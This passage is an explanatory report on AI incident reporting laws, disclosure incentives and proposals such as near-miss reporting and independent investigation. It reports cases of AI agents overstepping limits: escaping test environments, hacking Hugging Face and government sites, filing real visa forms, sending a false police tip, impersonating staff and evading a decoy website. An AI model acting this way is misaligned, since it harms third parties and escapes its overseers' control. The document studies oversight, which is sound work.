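When an AI model misbehaves during a company's own tests, the company may be the only one that knows. Journalists can't cover the incident and databases can't record it until someone discloses it. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents to the government. But these laws cover a small share of AI harms, and none requires anyone to publish individual reports.

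### The reporting laws

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under Article 73, companies that supply or use high-risk systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants, must report them to national authorities. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an incident is serious if it leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property.

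Article 73 covers more everyday uses of AI, but reporting under it will start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, there may be no European total. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the reports made under the two articles.

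California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of companies have trained one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
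- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

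New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that aligned key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which also starts in 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline.

| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
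|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
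| What the public sees | No duty to publish | An anonymised yearly summary | Reports exempt from the public records law |

(California's 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority.)

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) explains that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. This deadline is less strict than it looks, because a company that spends a month investigating may not have determined anything yet. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and the date of discovery is similarly open to dispute.

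Both states can fine companies for violations. O'Melveny, a law firm, puts California's maximum for large developers at $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the attorney general announced the unit in November 2026. The New York office that will receive the reports made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

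### What the public will learn from the reports

California has not yet published a count of critical safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of them, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The summary will cover incidents the office has reviewed, which may not include every incident it has heard about. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it rarely reviews the public's reports, the official count will depend almost entirely on companies' own reports.

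Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the summary must be anonymous. Johnson (2025) noted for the news site CalMatters that the public will not learn which models were involved. New York will also exempt its reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how someone stole a model's weights could help the next thief. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the count. The Marshall Project could check the government's records of deaths in custody only because a flaw in a website exposed the names. Nobody will be able to check an anonymous total against the AI Incident Database in that way.

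The reports may not contain much detail. By law, California's reporting form must include the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's form must include the same items, according to IRMI. Neither list includes the model's name or the number of people harmed, although a company could mention them in its description.

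### Harms that nobody has to report

The state laws would probably not require anyone to report the suicide, the wrongful arrest or the biased credit model from the previous section. The laws cover only frontier models, and the arrest and the credit refusals probably involve specialised software instead. A chatbot linked to a suicide may well run on a frontier model, but a single death falls far short of the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that gives a bad answer has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

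On paper, the EU's rules would do better. A suicide could be a serious incident under Article 55 if the model contributed to it. The credit refusals could infringe fundamental rights, which would bring them under Article 73 once its reporting duties apply. But in both cases, the company could report the harm only after learning of it and connecting it to its system.

The computing power threshold also leaves gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to the danger from AI agents, which depends more on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they have. They also point to open models, which anyone can download and run. The developer usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, so a reporting duty on the developer alone will miss many incidents.

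In fairness, the state laws have a narrower aim than counting every harm. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about the risks of the most advanced models, so that lawmakers can write better policies later. A narrow definition suits that purpose if it catches the early signs of a catastrophe, but in its first year the law excluded an event that looked very much like such a sign.

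### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a security evaluation the company was running and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

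This is unsurprising given the statute's wording. "Loss of control" seems to describe what happened, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model acting alone counts only if it materialises a catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility, deception, would require evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

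OpenAI notified authorities in Europe of the breach. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear, though, whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. It caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

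OpenAI also published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says that the voluntary investigations into this and similar incidents produced useful lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either.

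The same event would therefore add nothing to California's count but might belong in a European one. As of late November 2026, Fischer and Presta knew of no AI "breakout" that clearly met the definition in California, New York or Illinois. California's first yearly summary could be almost empty, even though AI agents broke into several organisations' systems that year. A zero from California could be accurate and still mislead readers about what had happened, whereas the eleven states that told the Justice Department that nobody had died in their prisons were wrong.

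### What companies have disclosed voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from sources other than legally required reports. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several cases of its own that month. In one, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode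 to the government.

Most counts would probably leave this case out, because nobody was hurt and the applications had no effect beyond whatever work they caused. A database that accepts near misses might include it, but an editor would have to decide whether it was one incident or 20. The case still matters because a model that submits a real form when a practice one fails could do the same with a bank transfer.

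Voluntary disclosure can be slow. In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. In both cases, the company took longer to notice the incident than to report it:

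| Case | Incident | Company notices | Authorities learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | September |
| False tip to police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of OpenAI's one-month delay in telling Australia, if the law had covered the breach and required OpenAI to tell the victim. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A report to California might not have reached Australia either, because SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the governor, state legislators, state agencies and the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

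Google was slower to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited nearly two months and confirmed the hacks only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. If the newspaper had not heard about the hacks, they might still be missing from every public list.

These disclosures are valuable, but they can't show which company has the most dangerous models. OpenAI's 19 cases may reflect more misbehaviour, more testing, a more thorough search or greater willingness to publish. Kumar and colleagues gave the same warning about the Agent Incident Registry.

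As with arrest-related deaths, the number of known cases also depends on when someone looks for them. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face breach, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A plot of AI incidents by publication date would show a surge in the autumn of 2026, but many of those incidents had happened months earlier.

### What listed companies tell investors

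Companies listed on US stock exchanges have a separate duty to disclose important risks and events to investors. Their filings are public, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them, so they are one possible place to look for AI incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, studied what companies disclosed about incidents in the AI Incident Database. Of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, they could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events from the following 12 months, and classified the most specific disclosure they found.

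| Strongest disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings often gave little detail. A filing counted as a general warning if it mentioned either the type of technology or the type of harm, and only 84 of the 278 matched both. An investor might read that AI systems can produce inaccurate results and not learn that the company's own system had already harmed someone.

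The researchers probably didn't overlook many disclosures. For 40 incidents where they had found no specific disclosure, they read all the relevant filings in full and found nothing they had missed. Changing the search period to 6, 18 or 24 months made little difference. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but when the researchers excluded the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining 53 incidents still had no specific disclosure of the event or its legal consequences.

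Every incident in the sample was already in a public database, usually because journalists had covered it, so the finding does not mean that companies kept 300 incidents secret. Companies may also have discussed some of them in press releases or on their websites, which the researchers did not check. The sample excludes incidents that never became public, so the study can't show how often companies disclose those.

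Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3% is close to the 1.7% that Allmendinger and colleagues found in their larger sample. Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent. Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved. For half the incidents, the company had not done so before the incident or in its next filing.

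Whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk depended heavily on who bore the harm. They had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. They contained no risk matching another incident that month, in which changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

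Companies have become better at warning investors. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies left the warning unchanged, or revised it only in general terms, after 88% of the incidents whose risk they had already disclosed.

### Why silence can be legal

US securities law requires companies to disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on both its likelihood and its size. A harm can ruin someone's life and still be too small to affect the share price of a company like Alphabet. If the victim sues and the company expects to lose a lot of money, the same harm may become material.

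The few disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found fit this explanation. Most involved formal legal action or a clear effect on the company's accounts, including reported impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. The study did not find that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, but with only seven substantive disclosures, it could easily have missed a difference.

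During the period studied, no US rule specifically required listed companies to report AI incidents. A separate rule requires them to report material cybersecurity incidents in a dedicated part of a form. The securities regulator has declined to write special rules for AI and relies on the general test of materiality.

A company can still break the law through what it does disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues note that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. But they don't conclude from a missing disclosure that a company broke the law, because they can see what the company wrote but not what the incident cost it.

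Many incidents fall outside securities law. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which was privately owned, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so future studies may be able to include it.

The filings are therefore a poor substitute for an official count of AI harms. They might show which harms became expensive for large companies, but they are bound to leave out most others.

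### The federal measures of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face breach. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House tried to require reporting without a law. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must immediately report any incident involving one of their models and act quickly to repair the damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to do so.

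The word "must" is stronger than the legal position. A company that ignored the demand might lose the government's goodwill, but it is unclear what law it would have broken.

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

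The agencies' definition is far more useful for counting than California's. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. It counts even if it affects no one outside the company. An event caused mainly by an attacker's instructions is not a control incident. The agencies also have a category for near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

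By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was almost certainly a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. Neither required a report under California's law, because its definition depends mostly on how much harm an event caused. The federal definition depends on whether the company's controls failed. A company can usually establish that sooner than it can establish the harm, and an event can count before anyone has died.

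Even so, the developer would have to decide which actions were "significant", so two companies could keep very different records of the same behaviour. The agencies have set up channels for developers to share information about incidents and near misses, but using them is voluntary. The practices also cover only training and evaluation, so even a complete set of reports would include agents that escape from a test but not a chatbot that encourages a member of the public to harm themselves.

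## Why institutions stay silent and what makes them report

A company with no enforceable duty to report an incident needs some other reason to do so. Reporting takes staff time, invites lawsuits and embarrasses the people responsible. Silence costs nothing unless somebody discovers the incident. A company that cares only about its own costs will report when:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of exposure after staying silent

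A hypothetical company learns that one of its AI agents entered a client's database without permission. Reporting the incident would cost $2 million: $500,000 to investigate, $1 million in legal claims and $500,000 in lost business. If the company stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it would pay the same $2 million, plus a $1 million fine and another $2 million in business lost because it hid the incident, for a total of $5 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence would cost $500,000 on average, a quarter of the cost of reporting.

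| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $0.5 million | Silence |
| The fine rises to $5 million | $2 million | $0.9 million | Silence |
| The chance of discovery rises to 50% | $2 million | $2.5 million | Reporting |
| Companies that report are immune from the legal claims | $1 million | $0.5 million | Silence |
| Immunity, and a 25% chance of discovery | $1 million | $1.25 million | Reporting |

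If the chance of discovery stayed at 10%, the fine would have to exceed $16 million for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent. The maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York is $1 million.

Some companies report because the victim needs to know. An employee who fears for their job may keep quiet even when reporting would be better for the company. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's new law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose shared infrastructure that would make reporting cheaper.

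A company can also avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to search for one, and searching is expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised access covered 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026). Two days of that review cost as much as the maximum fine.

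### When police can certify the cause of death

The best causal evidence about these incentives comes from policing. Laws in 23 US states let police or sheriffs in at least some counties certify the cause of a death under certain conditions. In some of these counties the sheriff is also the lead death investigator, so a sheriff whose agency killed someone may decide how the death is recorded.

Celislami, Kastoryano and Mastrobuoni (2023), in *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity*, tested whether letting police certify deaths affects how many police killings go unreported. They compared counties where police can certify deaths with adjacent counties where they can't. To estimate the unreported killings in each county, they took the number of police killings listed by Mapping Police Violence from 2013 to 2019 and subtracted the number that police had reported to the FBI's homicide file.

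Comparing neighbours helps because they tend to be alike, and the researchers found that theirs were similar in population, crime, income, racial make-up and voting. The laws also arose for reasons that have little to do with police violence. States and counties began to require more medical expertise in death investigations in the late 1800s, but that movement almost stopped in the mid-1990s, leaving a patchwork of laws. If that patchwork is unrelated to how violent the local police are, a difference between neighbours probably comes from the law.

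Counties where police can certify deaths had 46% more unreported killings than their neighbours. They also reported 35% more homicides with "undetermined" circumstances to the FBI, which suggests that police had moved some killings into that category. A smaller share of their police agencies took part in the FBI's crime statistics, by 3.6 percentage points for the main program and 18.3 points for a newer one that collects more detail about each crime.

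The researchers reject the innocent explanation that journalists find more killings where a sheriff certifies deaths because they watch those places more closely. Closer press coverage would not lead police to report more undetermined homicides. It mattered whether the police could certify the death themselves, but the researchers found no difference between coroners and medical examiners, between elected and appointed officials, or between doctors and people without medical training.

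The 46% compares the numbers of killings missing from the file, not the shares of all killings that are missing. Suppose police in one group of counties kill 100 people and report 50 of the deaths, about the national share in those years. The neighbouring group, with 46% more missing, would have 73 unreported killings. Police there could have killed 100 people and reported 27, or killed 123 and reported 50, in which case the file covered 41% of the killings. Celislami and colleagues found some signs of more killings rather than fewer reports. Police who expect little scrutiny may kill more people as well as hide more deaths, and the study can't fully separate the two.

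The study has other limits. It is a working paper, and it relies on Mapping Police Violence's count being accurate, or at least on its errors being unrelated to who certifies deaths. The result comes from White deaths and, in some versions of the analysis, Hispanic deaths. The researchers found no effect for Black people, possibly because the counties they compared have a smaller share of Black residents than the country as a whole. Neighbouring counties in different states may also differ in unmeasured ways. Still, Celislami and colleagues cite a separate study of California that found more unreported killings in counties where the sheriff is the coroner.

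The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company decides whether its agent's actions were "significant" enough to count, or whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The county study is a good reason to have someone else decide, though it does not show how large the effect would be for AI.

### Why the grant penalty did not work

Under the 2013 Death in Custody Reporting Act, a state that failed to report could lose up to 10% of a federal grant. But state officials usually learned of a death only when a local police department, sheriff or jail told them, and most could not force those agencies to report.

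Jeffrey Sedgwick, who once ran the statistics bureau and now works with states on their reports, told The Marshall Project that the penalty was unlikely to change much because some local agencies receive little or no grant money. For them, losing it could be cheaper than collecting the data. He said they look at the work involved and ask, "What's in it for me?" Mississippi officials admitted that local agencies were not taking part, and the federal file contained one jail death for the whole state.

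The Justice Department had also never withheld any money by August 2025, when The Marshall Project published its article. In the formula above, the chance of a penalty was therefore close to zero, even for agencies that depended on the grant. However, the statistics bureau lost the job of collecting the data because of the penalty.

It is less clear why the department never used the penalty. One possible reason is that withholding money for crime victims or public defenders because a sheriff failed to file a form would be hard to defend. David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight suggested another reason, that bad data embarrassed the department and the deaths embarrassed police and prisons. Wei and Heim describe the same problem among regulators in other industries, who sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because a high number would reflect badly on them.

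Thomas Bush, a former FBI official, recommended designing the data collection with police, as the FBI does, so that agencies report voluntarily. That might reduce confusion and mistrust, but cooperation alone is not enough, since the FBI's homicide file missed about half of police killings.

Penalties can work better when they fall on whoever has the facts. Wei and Heim cite research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies tried harder to prevent breaches. AI reporting laws resemble these laws more than the 2013 Act because they put the duty to report on the developer. Whether anyone will enforce them is still unknown.

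### Companies that look harder can seem worse

Suppose one company's models cause 100 incidents in a year, and it finds and publishes 60 of them. Another company's models cause 200 incidents, but it finds only 10 and publishes 5. In a public database, the first company appears 12 times as dangerous as the second, although it had half as many incidents. Searching for incidents brings the first company worse publicity, which gives it a reason to search less next year.

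OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, explained how the company would investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models, and included six reports. The headline of Wheatley's (2026) *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* called them "six more worrying incidents". This was fair, since OpenAI itself described some of the behaviour as concerning, but a company that published nothing that day got no such headline.

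Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026). The companies that searched most thoroughly could have the longest lists of such episodes.

Testers face the same problem, because a tester that never checks its logs has no incidents to publish. During a routine evaluation of AI models' hacking skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what they can do.

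A long list of published incidents does not prove that a company is open, because the company may have held back others. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public.

This bias would be easier to correct if companies published their findings along with which logs they had searched, for which months, and with what tools. Readers could then tell a company with few incidents from one that had barely searched.

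### Confidential reporting and limited immunity

Aviation has the best-known system for making reporting less risky. Aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA rather than to the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to TinyFish's summary of the terms, the FAA also waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

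NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has uncovered hazards that no other source had revealed, according to Wei and Heim. American railways copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral recipient did not persuade companies that saw little benefit in taking part.

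AI may turn out more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

Several proposals would adapt the idea anyway. GovAI recommends a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for an anonymised voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Many of them work for insurers, who would benefit from the data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Because a company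 has already paid the deposit, it loses money if it doesn't take part, but someone still has to notice when it isn't reporting honestly.

The main objection to immunity is that victims may lose compensation. In the invented example, the company avoids $1 million in legal claims, so its client does not receive that money. Protecting companies only from government fines would preserve the client's claim, but companies would still face most of the cost of reporting. A reasonable compromise is to stop regulators from using a prompt report to punish an honest mistake, while still letting victims sue and giving no protection for deliberate concealment.

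Anonymity also makes counting harder. If a report does not give the company or the date, nobody can tell whether it describes an incident already in a public database. Aviation's system is therefore a better model for learning about hazards than for counting incidents. A neutral body could solve part of this problem by keeping the identifying details confidential and checking for duplicates itself.

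### Compulsory reports of near misses

GovAI also recommends making developers report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use of a model. One reason is that a regulator that waits for deaths will have few cases to learn from, and will learn from each only after someone has died. Near misses are much more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

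If a rule covered every odd action by an AI agent, two companies might send regulators tens of thousands of reports, more than they would have time to read. A vague rule would be easy to evade. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled its vehicles over the problems the regulator had identified.

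Companies can also exploit exceptions in a clear rule. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule that lists specific events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, would be harder to evade than one based on how dangerous an event might have been.

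Near-miss reporting schemes in other industries tend to be voluntary, and the safety researchers Wei and Heim reviewed agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. A compulsory scheme could respect this by imposing no penalty for a near miss but a substantial one for hiding it.

### Reports from employees and users

An employee who knows about an incident that the company has decided not to report doesn't bear the company's legal costs, but could lose their job for reporting it. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. Whistleblower protection therefore has to do more than hide a name, especially if only three or four people could have known the facts. Investigators may also be unable to ask an anonymous sender follow-up questions.

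Users can report harms that a company never noticed. But in a European Commission poll of people who had problems with products, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most of their complaints will go to the businesses that run the chatbots and apps, and officials won't count them unless those businesses have to pass them on. Users may also mistake an ordinary fault for a dangerous one, so somebody has to sort the complaints.

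A count is generally more complete when more kinds of reporters contribute to it. According to one estimate cited by Wei and Heim, the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a similar mixture for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and professionals could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. All reports would include the same basic information. Dixon and Frase point to American healthcare, where relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that nobody could properly compare.

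Wei and Heim agree that reporting should cover more people but warn against using one system for both learning and punishment. An engineer is unlikely to describe a mistake candidly to the agency that could fine their employer. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets regulators act on the public's complaints. However, one incident may then produce three reports. Without shared identifiers or careful record matching, these duplicates could make the total less accurate even if reporting improves.

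### Preserved records and independent investigation

A report is hard to check if the company has deleted the evidence. GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must keep, and that agents be easier to trace to whoever runs them. Keeping logs also makes it riskier for a company to stay silent, because an investigator or a court may read them years later. But logs cost money to store and may contain users' private conversations. A rule could limit both problems by requiring companies to keep records of agents' actions longer than ordinary chats.

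Someone independent then has to examine the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the breach. It took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of the company's models worth about $400,000. But OpenAI chose the dates METR examined, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation also excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI handled its own investigation.

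An investigator who can look only at dates chosen by the company may describe that incident accurately and still miss the larger pattern. In this case, the non-profit research group Transluce later found signs of AI agents misusing a public web service at least as early as 6 March, and linked some of the activity to agents that others had traced to OpenAI.

Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, modeled on the transport boards that look for the root cause of an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no power to regulate, and Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate with it partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. The deaths-in-custody system never offered local police anything in return for their help.

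Washington State has tried something similar for deaths in custody. Since 2021, a committee has reviewed every such death, using medical records and information from the person's family. When it noticed a cluster of suicides at one place in a prison, it alerted the corrections department, which put up a barrier on a balcony. Fewer prisoners died in the state in 2024 than before the committee began its work, though it is too early to credit the committee. Investigators who prevent deaths can at least give institutions a better answer to Sedgwick's question about what they gain by reporting.

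### Discovery by outsiders

Outsiders can make discovery more likely without the company's permission. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web pages for security threats. It found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The agents also tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government website.

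A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive that agents had made crude, failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public. They published their findings whether or not the companies involved wanted them to, much as Fatal Encounters did with police killings.

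But outsiders can search only the traces that agents leave in public, and they may not be able to tell whose agents left them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an ongoing list that includes posts by volunteers, describes one possible case from October as "Model and operator unknown". Agents that stayed inside a company's network, or a chatbot that gave harmful advice in private, would not appear in these records. A company that learns which public services researchers are watching could also fix only the problems that appear there.

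An incident is most likely to be discovered when the affected organisation notices it. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden pages, tried to slip commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Twice, Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back.

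Epoch AI and Trajectory published accounts on the same day in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards.

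No regulator had required either account. Neely argues that the organisations behaved well because of "the certainty that the other party would publish". In the formula, the chance of discovery was close to 100%, so Trajectory would have gained nothing by staying silent. That is plausible, but Neely acknowledges that both organisations also had reputations to protect, and that two reports are weak evidence. Trajectory might have published anyway, since its business is finding and describing bad behaviour by AI models.

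Few victims are as well placed to report harm as Epoch. It could recognise an attack on its own website, understand the cause and publish an account that people in the industry would read. Someone wrongly refused a loan can't do any of this, so a lender that stays silent can expect the error to remain unreported.

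## Estimating unrecorded cases from two overlapping lists

Some harms appear on no list because nobody reports them and no outsider discovers them. Capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals, can estimate how many there are from two incomplete lists. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them are marked. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake are. She marked 100, so the lake holds about 400.

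Banks and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2015 to estimate how many police killings the Arrest-Related Deaths program had missed, by comparing its records with the FBI's homicide file.

### The formula

Over the eight years studied, the program recorded 3,620 killings and the FBI's file contained 3,385. The second figure includes killings in Florida, whose records the assessors collected separately because the state had sent the FBI none. They estimated that 1,681 killings were in both sources.

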